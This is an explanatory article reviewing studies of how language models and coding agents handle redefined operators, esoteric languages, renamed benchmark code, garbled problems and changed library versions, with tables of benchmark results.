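In Python, `len(x)` normally returns the length of x and `print(x)` displays x. The line `len, print = print, len` swaps the two names, so displaying the length of x then requires `len(print(x))` instead of `print(len(x))`. *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (Miceli-Barone et al., 2023) put similar swaps before ordinary Python functions and tested which continuation language models preferred. The models favoured the usual code, which the swap had made wrong, and some larger models favoured it more strongly than smaller ones. The usual code is valid only if the names keep their standard meanings. They almost always do in real programs, so training rarely penalises a model for failing to check.

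Those models are now old. Later studies made bigger changes by redefining a language's operators or using languages that models have rarely seen.

### A language in which plus means minus

Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, wrote out the complete formal rules of a small language similar to C. They gave 11 models these rules and a program, and asked for the final value of every variable. A rule in one of their notations, *small-step semantics*, describes a single step of a program's execution. The ordinary rule for addition looks like this:

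```text
   v3 = v1 + v2
-------------------
⟨v1 + v2, σ⟩ → v3
```

The top line is a condition, and the bottom line is the step it allows. The symbol σ stands for the current values of the variables. When a program has two numbers with a + between them, the rule replaces them with their sum, v3, in one step. Changing only the top line, to v3 = v1 − v2, makes + mean subtraction.

Suppose that plus and minus have traded meanings in this program (leaving out the lines that declare the variables):

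```c
x = 7;
y = (x + 2);
z = (y - 4);
```

The first line stores 7 in x. On the second line, one step replaces x with its value, turning (x + 2) into (7 + 2). The next step treats the plus sign as subtraction and gets 5, and a final step stores 5 in y. On the third line, the minus sign means addition, so z becomes 5 + 4 = 9. A model that reverts to the usual meanings would output 9 for y and 5 for z.

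The researchers swapped the meanings of twelve operators in pairs, including multiplication with division and "less than" with "greater than", without changing the program itself. A loop that begins `while (i < 10)` would then not run if i started at 0. In a separate test, they replaced the operators and keywords with letters from the little-known Caucasian Albanian script and defined each letter in the rules. A program written this way gives the same results as the original, but a model has to look up what each letter means.

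To check whether models fail because they can't read formal rules, the researchers had them match rules to plain-English descriptions, with five choices each time. Most models were almost always right, even for the changed rules.

The main test used 162 short programs, which the researchers had adapted from existing solutions to coding problems and given random variable names. In each table cell, the first number is for small-step rules and the second is for *K semantics*, a notation in which each rule covers a larger piece of the work.

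| Model | Ordinary rules | Swapped operators | Unknown symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, writing out steps | 77% / 75% | 2% / 3% | 48% / 56% |
| DeepSeek's Qwen 32B variant | 95% / 93% | 3% / 21% | 77% / 72% |
| QwQ-32B | 98% / 98% | 7% / 71% | 86% / 82% |
| o3-mini | 100% / 100% | 63% / 41% | 95% / 84% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% / 99% | 79% / 79% | 99% / 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% / 100% | 98% / 97% | 100% / 94% |

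In their abstract, Thimmaiah and colleagues report accuracy of up to 90% under ordinary rules, with drops of as much as 40 to 60 points when the rules change and the programs become more complex. But in the detailed scores, several models reached 99% or 100% under ordinary rules, and two lost more than 90 points when the operators swapped meanings, while Gemini 2.5 Pro lost at most 3 points.

A high score under ordinary rules doesn't show that a model followed the rules it received. GPT-5-mini scored 100% when the researchers supplied no rules at all, because it could treat the program as C.

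QwQ-32B's scores are the hardest to explain. With operators swapped, it solved 71% of the programs when the rules were in K notation, but only 7% with the same swap in small-step notation. The model could follow the new meanings, but whether it did depended on the notation. If it were always unable to set aside the usual meaning of +, its scores would have suffered in both.

### Conflicting meanings and new symbols

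On these short programs, most of the models did much worse with swapped operators than with unknown symbols. The comparison even slightly favours the swapped operators, because the unknown symbols lengthened the typical program from 81 tokens to 142. The main difficulty was therefore the conflict with a familiar meaning rather than the need to learn a new one.

With small-step rules, writing out intermediate steps raised Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 25% to 77% under ordinary rules and from 12% to 48% with unknown symbols. With swapped operators, however, accuracy fell from 5% to 2%, apparently because the steps helped the model execute the program as if it were ordinary C.

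The excuse that the models took the changed rules for mistakes is weaker here than it was for a puzzle with one altered word. A typing error might affect one operator, but it would hardly swap twelve in matching pairs, so a careful reader would conclude that the change was deliberate.

A *fuzzer*, a tool that generates random valid programs, produced longer test programs with a median length of 794 lines. With small-step rules, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 69% of these under ordinary rules, 39% with swapped operators and 47% with unknown symbols. GPT-5-mini scored 55%, 17% and 23%. Unlike on the shorter programs, unknown symbols lowered scores nearly as much as swapped operators did, perhaps partly because the symbols doubled the length of a typical program to about 19,000 tokens.

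In another task, models had to name, in order, the rules needed to execute a program in which no variable changes until the last step. With small-step rules, swapping the operators lowered no model's score on this task by more than 9 points, compared with as much as 92 points on final values. Naming the rule for a + expression is evidently easier than computing with it, because it doesn't require a result that conflicts with the usual meaning of +.

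The hardest task was to write out a full execution, with every rule and every intermediate state. Only four models managed this, and the best score was 35%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 35% under both kinds of changed rules and 32% under ordinary ones, so the changes can't be what made the task hard. The median execution had 20 steps, and a single mistake makes the whole answer wrong. A model that got each step right 95% of the time, independently of the others, would complete about 36% (0.95²⁰) of executions that long.

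### Predicting whether a program will fail

Long answers leave a lot of room for slips, so some of the same researchers tried a task with a very short answer. In *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) asked LLMs to predict whether a program would finish successfully or stop with an error and, if it stopped, which rule it would break. For each valid program they made five invalid versions, which divide by zero, take a remainder after division by zero, use a variable before declaring it, or have a `break` or `continue` outside a loop.

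The right answer can depend on the supplied rules. When multiplication and division swap meanings, `5 / 0` is a multiplication that equals 0, and `5 * 0` is a division by zero. The researchers also chose unknown symbols that are each one token long, which removed the extra length that had complicated the earlier comparison.

The models still did especially badly when the rules changed, whether through swapped operators or unknown symbols, and they did worse on longer programs. Marinov and colleagues conclude that the models rely on what they learned in training instead of applying the rules. The evidence for this is somewhat indirect. A model may have to trace many lines to find out whether a divisor is zero, so even a short answer can take a lot of work. Of the five errors, only division by zero directly involves a swapped operator, although swapped comparisons can also determine whether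 a program reaches a faulty line. The study covered only open models, so it doesn't show whether the commercial models that coped well with swapped operators would fail here.

### The same problems in esoteric languages

Programmers have created many *esoteric languages* as jokes, puzzles or experiments. Sharma and Chopra (2026), in *EsoLang-Bench*, used five of them to test models on unfamiliar code:

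- Brainfuck has eight commands, each a single character, which operate on a row of memory cells.
- Befunge-98 programs are laid out on a two-dimensional grid, and commands can turn the path of execution left, right, up or down.
- Whitespace uses only spaces, tabs and line breaks.
- Unlambda has no variables and builds everything, even numbers, from a few basic functions.
- Shakespeare programs look like plays, in which the characters' dialogue does the calculations.

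The benchmark, first released in March 2026, has 80 problems, from adding two integers to finding the longest increasing sequence in a list. Models received documentation for the language, and a solution counted only if it passed all six tests. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript. The best result in any esoteric language was 11.2%, or nine problems, by GPT-5.4 in Befunge-98. The best scores in the other esoteric languages were 6.2% in Brainfuck, 2.5% in Shakespeare, 1.2% in Unlambda and zero in Whitespace. Every problem solved in an esoteric language came from the easiest of the four levels.

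Adding three solved examples to the prompt raised accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points on average. Feedback from running the code helped more in some cases. GPT-5.4 scored 2.5% on its first attempt and achieved its best score when it could see its program's output and revise the code over up to five rounds. Having another model comment on the errors didn't improve results further.

GPT-5.4's Brainfuck and Befunge-98 programs usually ran but often gave wrong results, while 70% to 100% of its attempts in the other three languages failed before running. Models asked for Whitespace code added English text or the markers that usually surround code in a chat, even after being told to use no visible characters. The test's interpreter rejected these programs, although Whitespace is defined to ignore visible characters. Ignoring them might not have helped much, because the spaces and line breaks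 in the added text would still have counted as commands.

Some of these failures are misapplied patterns, but many are closer to inability. A model asked about swapped operators can revert to the ordinary meaning of +, whereas most programs have no familiar Brainfuck version for it to reuse. Wrapping Whitespace code in visible text is a misapplied pattern, because that habit works in nearly every other language.

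### Agents that write programs to write programs

Three months later, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) got very different results with some of the same models. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, they tested six coding agents on the same 80 problems, leaving out Unlambda because its interpreter was too slow. Each agent worked through all the problems in one session, with a folder for its files. It could run its programs any number of times and submit up to three solutions per problem for grading on hidden tests. After each submission it learned how many tests it had passed, but not what they contained.

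| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.8% | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 87.5% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 86.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 70.0% | 80.0% | 15.0% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8% | 21.3% | 13.8% | 6.3% | 32.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3% | 7.5% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 24.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3% | 2.5% | 6.3% | 5.0% | 11.3% |

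When the researchers repeated the sessions twice, no score changed by more than two problems. The six agents' scores had been much closer together on the Python tasks of SWE-bench Verified, between 73% and 80%. Kimi K2.5's result needs some caution because the study's configuration table lists its model identifier as kimi-k2-thinking, which may be a different Kimi model.

The strongest agents often didn't write Brainfuck or Befunge-98 themselves. They wrote Python programs, or *generators*, whose output was code in the target language. The researchers call this *metaprogramming*, and their instructions hadn't suggested it. A small example shows why it helps. To add the second Brainfuck cell to the first, one can write:

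```text
>[-<+>]<
```

The first symbol moves to the second cell. The commands in brackets then subtract 1 from that cell, move left, add 1 and move back, and they repeat until the second cell is zero. If the cells held 5 and 7, they end up holding 12 and 0. For cells that are further apart, a programmer has to count the arrows correctly every time. Two short Python functions can do the counting:

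```python
def go(a, b):
    return ">" * (b - a) if b >= a else "<" * (a - b)

def add_into(src, dst):
    return "[-" + go(src, dst) + "+" + go(dst, src) + "]"
```

With cells numbered from 0, `add_into(1, 0)` returns `[-<+>]`, and `add_into(2, 7)` returns `[->>>>>+<<<<<]`. This code works only if the source cell is already the current cell when the loop begins. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 wrote generators that tracked the current cell and added the necessary moves, so this condition was met automatically.

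Even adding two numbers from a user is difficult in Brainfuck. If someone types 5, the program receives the character's code, 53. A cell can't hold a number above 255, and the tests include negative numbers and sums such as 999 + 1. Opus 4.6's first solution, 1,884 characters written by hand, failed. It then wrote a Python generator for Brainfuck code that stored each decimal digit in its own cell. The resulting program had 24,500 characters and passed every test, and Opus 4.6 reused the generator for later problems.

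### Banning generators and sharing them

To find out how much the generators mattered, Sharma and colleagues made the two strongest agents write Brainfuck directly. Opus 4.6 fell from 64 solved problems to 27, and GPT-5.4 from 79 to 29. Both also did much worse in Befunge-98. The generators did not have to be written in Python. GPT-5.4 solved 77 problems with JavaScript generators and 79 with Rust ones, while Opus 4.6 solved 63 with JavaScript and 55 with Rust.

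The ban also removed the agents' access to a command line, so they may have lost other useful tools, such as scripts for testing. Even so, 29 problems is far more than the five that GPT-5.4 solved in Brainfuck in the earlier study, when it had at most five rounds of feedback. Having more chances to test and revise probably explains much of that gain, and generators probably explain most of the rest.

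To test whether weaker agents could succeed if someone explained the approach to them, the researchers wrote a detailed guide based on Opus 4.6's work. They advised agents to treat Python as a compiler, store numbers digit by digit and fix mistakes in the generator instead of the generated code. In another condition, agents also received a library of working Python code. For Brainfuck, the library could assign memory cells, do decimal arithmetic and print numbers. For Befunge-98, it was a simple simulator for testing programs. The library contained no solutions to the problems. The table shows how many of the 80 problems each agent solved.

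| Agent | Brainfuck: no help → advice → library | Befunge-98: no help → advice → library |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 → 12 → 64 | 64 → 66 → 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 → 8 → 53 | 11 → 15 → 64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 → 3 → 7 | 4 → 5 → 4 |

The advice made almost no difference, while the library brought Sonnet 4.6 level with Opus 4.6 in Brainfuck and ahead of it in Befunge-98. Knowing a good strategy was evidently not enough for these agents, because they couldn't write the code it required. The Brainfuck library also handled reading, calculating and printing numbers, which is the hardest part of many of these problems. Haiku 4.5 still solved very few problems with the same library.

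The results were similar when the researchers varied how many times an agent could run its programs on each problem. Opus 4.6 solved more as the limit rose, Sonnet 4.6 improved in Befunge-98 but not in Brainfuck, and Haiku 4.5 stayed near the bottom even with unlimited runs. Running code helps a model with unfamiliar rules only if the model can work out from a failed run what to change.

### Why earlier agents did so much worse

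The earlier coding-agent results on Sharma and Chopra's project page for *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) are very different from those from June. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex, solved 11 of the 80 Brainfuck problems (13.8%). Agents were about twice as accurate as models without tools. Sharma and Chopra treat the performance gap between Python and esoteric languages as evidence that models rely on memorised training data instead of genuine reasoning.

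The page doesn't describe how those agents worked, so the reason for the difference has to be inferred. The results under the ban on generators show that writing Brainfuck directly could by itself have lost an agent most of its score. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because GPT-5.4 still solved 36% of the problems under the ban. The June instructions also pushed agents to keep trying by ruling out untested submissions, promising unlimited time, and requiring an agent to use all three submissions before giving up on a problem. An agent with fewer runs or no saved files would have had less chance to develop a generator and reuse it. A weaker model could also explain the low score, since GPT-5.4 mini solved only 6.3% of the Brainfuck problems even with all the advantages of the June set-up.

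The early results were a poor guide to what agents could do. GPT-5.4, tested at the same reasoning setting in both studies, scored low in the original test but solved almost everything as an agent. Its low scores therefore did not show that it was unable to solve the problems in these languages. The original conclusion still largely holds for the weakest agents.

### Unfamiliar or simply difficult

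Sharma and Chopra attribute the low scores mainly to a lack of training data. In May 2026, GitHub, a site where programmers share code, had 684,596 projects labelled Python, 2,028 labelled Brainfuck and 86 labelled Befunge-98. They argue that difficulty alone can't explain the results, since AI systems have solved olympiad problems and made mathematical discoveries.

That argument shows that models can do some very hard things, but not that Brainfuck would be easy for them if they had seen more of it. The benchmark has no scores for human programmers, though one of its creators solved most of the problems using the same documentation. The project counts also don't predict which language is hardest. Models did better in Befunge-98 than in Brainfuck, although Brainfuck is far more common. Befunge-98 has single commands for reading and adding whole numbers, while a Brainfuck program has to implement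 those operations from scratch.

The agents' results support the same conclusion. Their instructions included Brainfuck's rules, which fit in an eight-line table. When they wrote Brainfuck directly, they failed at keeping track of hundreds or thousands of symbols, which Python could do for them. In Whitespace, where no model had solved anything without tools, three agents solved every problem. Opus 4.6 began by writing an 84-line program that turned readable commands such as "push" and "add" into spaces, tabs and line breaks. Much of the difficulty in Whitespace was producing invisible text, not understanding the commands.

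A fair test of unfamiliarity would use a new language that is no harder than Python, and both *EsoLang-Bench* and the agent study suggest invented languages for future work. The tests with unknown symbols come close to this, because they change how a language looks but not its structure. On short programs, new symbols lowered the scores of GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro by at most 6 points. The models only had to predict what a program does, and writing one may be harder, but the result suggests that unfamiliar symbols alone are a small obstacle for strong reasoning models.

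### Whether working through tools counts as understanding

If understanding means handling a domain's problems correctly, then GPT-5.4 understands Brainfuck quite well when it has an interpreter, but not when it answers with little or no feedback. Working in Python did not let the agent avoid the language, because its generator had to describe Brainfuck correctly. Someone who didn't know that a Brainfuck loop stops when the current cell reaches zero could not write `add_into` except by luck. The agent also used its generator on many different problems, which a memorised program would not allow.

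A stronger objection is that the agent relied partly on the interpreter. An agent can try something, see that it fails and change it without being able to predict the result. People who define understanding as an internal model of a domain could say that some of the model was in the agent's files. The library experiment supports them, because copying those files to Sonnet 4.6 raised its Brainfuck score more than fivefold. But the files alone are not enough, since they did almost nothing for Haiku 4.5.

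Sharma and colleagues compare the agents' behaviour to the *extended mind*, an idea the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed in 1998. On this view, a notebook that someone constantly relies on can be part of that person's thinking. The researchers use the idea only as a label and don't claim that it explains how language models think.

Someone who needs working code usually cares most about how well the combined system performs. Its success still depends on having an interpreter and knowing the right output, which is easy when the task is to add two numbers. The agents were also told in their instructions that the language was unusual. If a language looked like C but its plus sign meant minus, an agent could discover the change immediately by running `7 + 2`, but it would first need a reason to run that test.

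## Known benchmarks with their recognisable features removed

Renaming a program's variables should not affect someone who can follow the program, but it may hurt a model that depends on having seen the usual version. Researchers have applied such meaning-preserving edits to whole benchmarks. They remove the names, wording or layout that make each task recognisable, keep the task and its correct answer the same, and measure how much of a model's performance remains. Changing one rule in a program does the opposite, because the program still looks familiar but the old answer is now wrong.

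If a model performs worse after a benchmark's recognisable features are removed, this shows that it depended on those features, but not that it applied a pattern where it is invalid, because every condition that held before the edit still holds.

### What models remember of SWE-bench

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from 12 public Python projects, has been the main benchmark studied this way. In each task, a model gets a project's code from before a real fault was fixed and the *issue*, a written report of the fault. The model has to change the code so that it passes tests the model can't see. The projects are popular and their developers' fixes are public, so both are likely to be in the training data.

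OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test that used GPT-5 to question three other models about each benchmark task over 15 turns. All three reproduced details of some tasks from memory. Gemini 3 Flash was given only the ID of a task from Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites, and wrote out the fix, which replaces `$` with `\Z` in a rule for valid usernames so that a name can't end with a line break. The corrected line became part of Django, so a model could learn it from Django's code without seeing the benchmark.

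Such knowledge can determine whether a model passes. The tests for another Django task require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly request. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that Django may have added it around version 4.1. OpenAI also examined 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* because it estimated that about 30% of the newer tasks were broken too.

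Other researchers asked models to name the files that needed changing without showing them any code. Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) found in *The SWE-Bench Illusion* that the best model named a correct file for 76% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, but that accuracy was at most 53% for projects outside SWE-bench. Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025) reported a larger gap in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, where two Claude models named every changed file for about 64% of SWE-bench Verified tasks and 8% to 19% of tasks in comparable collections. The gap narrowed to about 72% against 30% to 45% when one correct file was enough, so part of the larger gap probably arose because fixes in the other collections more often involved several files.

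A model can remember facts about a task without copying the solution. *SWE Atlas* (2026) gave agents refactoring tasks, which require reorganising code without changing what it does, and compared their successful solutions with the public ones. The agents' code differed too much from the public solutions to have been recalled verbatim.

### Turning QuerySet into LedgerSuite

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) began by measuring how much models remembered of SWE-bench Verified. Experts split each issue into parts and showed them to a model one at a time, starting with the most general. After each part, they checked whether the model's reply contained facts about the task that they had not yet shown it. For every model tested, they found clear signs of recall in more than 65% of tasks. In more than 18%, the model recalled details of the fix or its tests. The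 65% figure apparently includes tasks where a model named only the right file or function, which someone who knows Django well might guess.

To find out whether models benefit from such familiarity, the researchers built a system called SchrodingerRepo, which changes a task at four levels:

- Level 1 rewrites the issue in different words.
- Level 2 renames the project's own files, folders, classes and functions.
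- Level 3 changes the order of functions and classes within a file.
- Level 4 rewrites the code around the fault so that it looks different but behaves the same, including the fault.

At level 2, a program splits each name into words and replaces each word with the same substitute everywhere. `QuerySet`, Django's class for a collection of database records, becomes `LedgerSuite`, and "Query" also becomes "Ledger" in other names. The files keep their original names, and a translator converts names in the agent's commands and in the results. If the agent searches for `LedgerSuite`, the computer searches for `QuerySet` and the agent sees the results with the new names. Names that belong to Python or to outside libraries stay the same.

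For levels 3 and 4, the researchers kept a changed version only if it still passed the tests that the original code passed and still failed the tests that reveal the fault. Reviewers also checked 100 random samples from each level. The table shows the combined results for all four levels. An action is one step by the agent, such as searching for a name or opening a file.

| Model | Tasks | Pass@1, original | Pass@1, changed | Average actions |
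|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 500 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 20 → 33 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 500 | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11 → 20 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 500 | 72.8% | 66.8% | 46 → 100 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 300 | 56.7% | 42.3% | 51 → 92 |

Accuracy fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. The largest drop was for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, which the researchers tested only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of recall, so it is not directly comparable with the others. The models kept between 75% and 92% of their original accuracy, so most of their success did not depend on the familiar presentation. The study did not include the strongest models of late 2026.

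Renaming had the largest effect, lowering the first three models' scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points on its own. Rewriting the issue made no difference to two of them and lowered the third's score by 2.0 points. Reordering or rewriting the code lowered scores by 0.8 to 3.4 points.

More than 80% of the extra actions went into exploring the project rather than editing or testing. In one Django task, the framework was overwriting a method a programmer had defined. With the original names, the agent searched the right folder for methods with "display" in their names and quickly found the fault. After the names were changed, it had to list folders, read files and run small experiments to find the same code. It arrived at the same fix, but needed 217 actions instead of 37. Agents were limited to 250 actions per task, so a slower search could also make them fail some tasks they could otherwise solve.

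### Familiarity or added difficulty

The name `LedgerSuite` is not only unfamiliar but misleading, because it suggests accounting instead of database queries. It might also slow down a programmer who had never heard of Django. The changes could therefore have lowered accuracy by making the tasks harder for everyone.

To test this, Chen and colleagues applied the same changes to 110 tasks created after the release of GPT-5.4-mini, which the model could not have seen in training. It solved 17.27% of them both before and after the changes, and its average number of actions rose by only 8%, compared with 76% on the older tasks. They conclude that the changes removed familiarity that had helped the model and did not make the tasks intrinsically harder.

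The control supports this explanation but is small. A score of 17.27% is 19 of 110 tasks. If the changes had reduced accuracy by the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified, the model would have solved 14 or 15, and chance could hide a difference that small. The researchers also ran the control on only one model. The much smaller rise in actions is probably better evidence, because it does not depend on so few solved tasks.

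A drop in score is much harder to interpret without a control of this kind. *RepoMirage* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also changed SWE-bench Verified projects without changing how they behave, and the average score of eight models fell from 66.8% to 49.8%. But it sent each import, the line that loads code from elsewhere, through a chain of four extra files, placed misleading near-copies beside the file that needed fixing, and moved constants into separate files. A programmer new to the project would also have to read more files after these changes, so the drop reflects both lost familiarity and added difficulty.

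### Problems garbled beyond human reading

A model that has seen a problem often enough may recognise it from a few fragments. Sendyka, Cabrera and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLM Performance for Code Generation on Noisy Tasks*, using 20 old LeetCode problems and 20 published in March 2025. The five models in the study, including DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o-mini, were all released before then. The researchers damaged each problem at ten levels of severity by adding typos, deleting words or cutting off the end.

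Four researchers with strong coding skills looked at examples and judged every programming problem above level 0.5 impossible to understand. Above level 0.7, the models still solved the old problems in 122 of 900 attempts (13.6%) but solved none of the new ones in another 900. The new problems were also harder. When the problems had their original wording, the models solved about 61% of the old ones and 33% of the new ones. But halving the 122 successes to allow for this still leaves about 60, so difficulty alone is unlikely to explain why the models solved none of the new problems above level 0.7.

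One truncated problem consisted only of the words "Given a signed 32-bit integ". All five models solved it by writing a function that reverses the digits of a number, although the text doesn't mention reversing. They had evidently matched the fragment to the opening of a well-known LeetCode problem.

Sendyka and colleagues call this behaviour *eager pattern matching*, meaning that a model uses superficial resemblances to solve problems too damaged for people to recognise, and that doing so leads to wrong answers on new problems. Guessing the original problem can be reasonable, because someone who pastes half of a famous problem into a chat probably wants the famous solution. It can likewise be reasonable to treat an odd word in a famous question as a slip.

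The habit causes errors when a problem resembles a familiar one but means something else. The researchers wrote a problem that resembles a famous one about finding the single median, or middle value, of two sorted lists combined. Theirs asks for the median of each list separately and does not state that the lists are sorted. For the lists 9, 1, 5 and 2, 8, 4, the correct answers are 5 and 4, while the median of all six numbers is 4.5. All five models wrote code for the single median of two sorted lists. They misapplied the pattern, because their code relies on an order that the problem does not guarantee. This example comes from an edit that changed the problem's meaning, not from the damaged problems.

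Garbled text can also make a model confuse one problem with another. All five models could solve a problem about which of two joined lists is longer when its text was readable. When the researchers garbled the text, three models answered the famous median problem instead, and the other two wrote unrelated code. The study used small samples and old models, so its percentages are a poor guide to current systems.

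### Standard algorithms in less familiar forms

Recognising a problem does not guarantee a correct program. Maveli, Vergari and Cohen (2026), in *Are you Synthesizing or Recalling?*, distinguish three ways in which a model might produce a well-known algorithm:

- *Synthesising* means working out a solution from the problem statement.
- *Retrieving* means rebuilding a known algorithm from what the model has learned, possibly in a form it has never seen.
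- *Reciting* is their term for verbatim recall.

They expect that synthesis may fail on new kinds of problem, that retrieval will become less reliable as the form differs more from the training data, and that recitation will fail as soon as the stored text no longer fits.

Their benchmark, AlgoREval, has 599 problems based on 77 standard algorithms in seven programming languages. Each problem names the algorithm, so the model does not have to work out which one to use. They tested 15 models, most with 7 to 34 billion parameters. They report an average accuracy of 41.2%, but that covers only the 13 open-weight models. Including the two commercial models raises it to about 45.5%. Scores ranged from 12.9% for CodeLlama-34B to 88.0% for gpt-oss-20B, so the average is a poor estimate of a particular model's accuracy.

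For algorithms on graphs, which are networks of linked points, the researchers also varied how the problem supplies the graph. An *edge list* names each pair of linked points, while an *adjacency matrix* has a row and a column for every point. These two describe the same graph:

```python
edges = [(0, 1), (1, 2)]

matrix = [[0, 1, 0],
          [1, 0, 1],
          [0, 1, 0]]
```

The 1 in the first row means that points 0 and 1 are linked. The algorithm stays the same, and only the code that reads the graph has to change. But the same model's accuracy on the same algorithm fell by more than 10 percentage points when a matrix replaced the edge list.

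Some of these failures could be misapplied patterns, since a loop that reads pairs of points works only if the input is a list of pairs. Others could be ordinary mistakes with rows and columns, and a pass rate can't distinguish the two. Strict marking adds failures that have little to do with the algorithm. For example, GPT-4o-mini found every *bridge* in a graph (a link whose removal would split the graph) but failed because it did not sort the bridges before printing them.

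To check for recitation, Maveli and colleagues compared different models' programs for the same problem. None of the 2,625 pairs compared were identical, and the average text similarity was 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a separate comparison, 80% of pairs used the same underlying approach. The researchers regard this as a sign of retrieval, but two models could also recite different sources. They accept that a program alone can't show whether a model retrieved or synthesised it.

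### Multiple-choice tests without the right answer

A model may also recognise the correct option in a multiple-choice question as familiar text. *From Small to Large* (2026) reports that models could reconstruct 25% of medical test questions from the answer options alone. Models that reconstructed more questions also answered more of them correctly (correlation 0.87). This suggests that the models had memorised test questions, though a more capable model might also be better at guessing a question from its options.

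*On the Limits of LLM Reasoning* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2026) removes the cue by replacing the correct option with "None of the other answers". For example, if a question asks for the capital of Australia and offers Sydney, Melbourne, Canberra and Perth, "None of the other answers" replaces Canberra and becomes the correct option. A model that looks for the option most strongly associated with the question may then choose Sydney, while one that rejects all three cities will still be right.

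All 16 models lost between 10% and 93% of their original accuracy. *None of the Others* (2025), an earlier paper by the same researchers, gives detailed scores for MMLU, a public test covering 57 subjects. On the English questions, o3-mini fell from 89% to 65%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 40%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo from 66% to 9%.

Memorisation can explain only part of this loss. The average loss was 57% on MMLU but still 50% on a set of university entrance questions that had never been public. The changed questions can also be harder, because a model has to rule out every wrong option instead of recognising the right one.

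GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 9%, well below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options, so it must have been avoiding the new option. Sánchez Salido and colleagues point out that "none of the others" is common in real tests but usually wrong. A model that has learned to avoid it is using a rule that works on most tests but fails on this one. This is closer to misapplying a pattern than to failing to recognise renamed code, because the edit made the usually wrong option correct. Models trained for reasoning lost much less accuracy, and DeepSeek-R1-70B lost only 10% of its accuracy on the English version of the unpublished questions.

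## Code written for real projects

Researchers deliberately changed most of the problems described so far, but in ordinary software work, conditions change without anyone planning a test. A library may get a new release, or a function written for a company's own staff may start to receive text from strangers. Code that was right before can then be wrong, as Ariane 4's software was wrong for Ariane 5.

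### Calls that were right in another release

A *library* is a collection of code whose functions other programs can call, and a new release can change what a call does. *Who Broke Me?* (2026) describes a chat-bot plugin for coffee-shop polls that moved from version 3.10.1 of lodash, a popular JavaScript library, to version 4.17.21. The change affected a function that picks random items from a list:

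```js
// lodash 3.10.1
_.sample(shops, 3);      // three random items

// lodash 4.17.21
_.sample(shops, 3);      // one random item (the 3 has no effect)
_.sampleSize(shops, 3);  // three random items
```

The old call still runs after the upgrade, because JavaScript doesn't check how many values a function receives. Whether the call is valid depends on the library's version, which programmers usually record in a different file.

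Public code contains calls written for many library releases, so a model learns old and new forms together. In *LLMs Meet Library Evolution*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied this effect in seven models, including GPT-3.5. They collected 145 pairs of functions, each with a *deprecated* function, which the library's maintainers advise against using and plan to remove, and its replacement. They took real code that used one or the other, cut it off just before the call, and had the models continue it. When a model used either function in the pair, it used the deprecated one 25% to 38% of the time.

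The rate of deprecated calls depended heavily on the surrounding code. It was 70% to 90% when the original programmer had used the deprecated function, and 9% to 18% when the programmer had used the replacement. Continuing old code in the old style can be correct, since the project may depend on an old release. Human developers also leave many outdated calls in place. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which developers eventually replaced only 22% of them.

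A fairer test tells the model which version to use. *GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) did this with 328 problems based on real changes in 26 Python libraries, and ran each answer with the stated version installed. The releases dated from 2014 to 2023, so most of the models had probably seen them in training. The leading models of the time, including o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved about half of the problems. In one typical failure, GPT-4o-mini drew a chart with a setting called `bw`, which the stated release had deprecated in favour of two others. Showing models the error from a failed test raised scores considerably, in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's case from 48.8% to 65.9%.

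Some of these failures probably came from plain inability. The models did worst on problems that required a newly added feature, which they may never have learned. They did best, at 55% to 65%, on problems where a function's behavior had changed, which is the kind of change most likely to go unnoticed. The study has no human scores for comparison.

Newer models do better. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 29 releases of three Python libraries. GPT-5.5 averaged 92.3 out of 100 on unchanged functions and 86.1 on functions that the maintainers had added, removed or changed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 89.3 and 82.4. The gap was widest for the most recent releases.

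When the models had to fill in a missing call, a description of the function raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points. Adding the library's version to the prompt did not raise it further. The models often changed their answers when the version was included, but the new answers were no better, probably because the models lacked information about what had changed. Few mistakes came from using a function's form from another release. Judging by the study's scoring, this happened in about 2% of GPT-5.5's answers on functions that had changed. The main tests allowed neither tools nor extended reasoning. In a repeat of the PyTorch test, reasoning raised the scores of three models, but the gap still grew with newer releases.

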